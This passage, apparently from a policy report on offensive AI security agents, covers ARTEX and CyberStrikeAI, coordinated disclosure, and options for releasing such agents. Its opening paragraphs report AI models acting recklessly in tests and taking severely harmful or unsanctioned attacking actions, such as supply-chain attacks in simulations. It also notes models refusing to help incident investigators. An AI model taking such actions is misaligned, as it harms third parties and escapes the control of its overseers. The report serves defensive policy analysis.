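Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. It has since added monitoring, hardened its test environments and set conditions for partners who run unreleased models without safeguards. Its pre-release checks now include tests modelled on the incidents. METR is investigating independently.

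Newer models are not reliably safer to test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later Anthropic models. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Researchers should therefore isolate the test rather than rely on the agent to respect its limits. A small university group may lack a security team like the one that caught AISI's problem, which is a reason to build a few well-guarded test ranges that many groups can apply to use.

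### Has publication helped attackers?

The evidence that academic papers have helped attackers is weak. AWS found references to research on offensive agents in the FortiGate attacker's plans and took them as a sign that the attacker follows the field. But a language model wrote the plans and may have added the references unprompted. Even if the attacker did use the research, it did not make them skilled.

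Published software helps attackers more directly. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* links the FortiGate attacker to CyberStrikeAI, a free framework with more than 100 tools. But the attacker did not need such a framework to guess the firewalls' passwords.

The free framework ARTEX is a better test case because attackers adopted it widely. According to the FBI, it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

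CISA says that ARTEX and similar frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of targets and the variety of routes attackers try, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. This is compatible with the FBI's view. Someone who could barely attack one organisation and can now attack 50 with well-known techniques has gained a lot, even though defenders face no new kind of attack.

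It is less clear how much of the gain came from publishing ARTEX in particular. CISA names four other frameworks that attackers use. The espionage group in 2025 built its own, and that year's extortionist used an ordinary coding agent. If 500 criminals use a newly published framework, and 400 of them would otherwise have used a similar one, publishing it added 100 attackers, although investigators would find the framework in 500 cases. Nobody knows the real proportion. The first good free framework probably helped attackers more than the fifth did, and helped unskilled criminals more than spies.

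Publication helped defenders too. Roh and colleagues could test their decoys against ARTEX because they had a copy, so their results apply to a tool that criminals use. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that the company's decoy sensors captured working memory from ARTEX agents during criminal campaigns. But these benefits mostly help defenders against ARTEX itself, and they would need that help much less if nobody had released it.

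### Lessons from coordinated disclosure

Security researchers had to decide what to publish long before AI agents existed. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a fix, often around 90 days, and then publishes the details. The private period gives the maker a head start on attackers, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry. Users can see from the published details why they need the update.

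Even a well-run disclosure leaves people exposed. When details of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, came out in December 2025, Amazon saw attempts to exploit it within hours, according to Moses. Few organisations can install a fix that quickly. Attacks can also begin before publication, as they did with the PHP flaw.

Vulnerability disclosure works for the flaws that an agent finds, because the maker of the affected product can repair them. It also works for weaknesses in a hosted model's safeguards, which the developer can change. In 2025, AISI worked with the NCSC on adapting disclosure to such safeguards. It does not work for the agent itself. Nobody can issue a fix for ARTEX, because it attacks unpatched servers and exposed login pages that belong to thousands of owners. A 90-day wait before its release would have helped only those who used the time to secure their systems.

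### Ways to share an agent

Researchers can choose between several ways to share their work, or combine them.

| Option | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can check, use and improve the agent | Attackers get it too, and the author can't recall it |
| Results without code | The public learns what agents can do | Outsiders can't easily check the results |
| Access for vetted users | Outsiders can check results and test their own systems | Some defenders don't qualify, and thieves target those who do |
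| Delayed release | Defenders get time to prepare | The agent may be more dangerous by then |
| Private reporting | Makers can fix flaws before attackers learn of them | It covers specific flaws, not the agent |

In practice, a full release cannot be undone. ARTEX's developer said the tool was for security testing and ended public releases after attackers used it against South Korean banks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The code was removed on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, and 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, and news of the attacks may have attracted new users, but the removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading.

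For *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing ARTEX in late November. That month, the Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI because of similar abuse, but independent versions of it also remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

Publishing results without code preserves much of the public benefit. Organisations could act on the news that an agent had solved Zero Energy without having a copy of that agent. Other scientists, however, need more than a score, because a flawed test network can make an agent look better than it is. Withholding the code also gives less protection than it used to, because a criminal with a good coding model may be able to rebuild the agent from a detailed description.

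Vetted access lets other researchers check the work without releasing the agent to everyone. RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to match types of access to AI models with the risks each creates. Those risks include theft from the trusted testers. In March 2026, an attacker used stolen keys to consume $600,000 worth of METR's model access over three weeks, according to SANS (2026). A government can also cut off access. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US export control order, SANS reports. A hospital or security firm that depends on a restricted agent therefore needs a fallback.

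Vetting also has to happen before an emergency. Siddik reports that when Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands and programs because the models' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

Delaying a release is useful only if defenders gain more from the wait than attackers do. ARTEX can run on almost any language model, so the same code would be more powerful six months later, when better models are available. An author who delays should therefore wait for a condition to be met, such as vendors having fixed the flaws the agent exploits, rather than for a set date.

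Whether researchers should publish an offensive agent depends on what it can do. Releasing the full code lets others check the work, and it carries little risk if the agent can act only inside simulators, like the reinforcement-learning agents that Schwartz and others trained, or is plainly weaker than the free ones attackers already have. A team whose agent can break into real networks better than any public tool should report the flaws it finds to the makers of the affected systems, publish its results, and give only vetted users access to the agent, on a secured test network. Some small organisations would then be unable to get a free copy to test their own systems, but a managed service with vetted access could run those tests for them.
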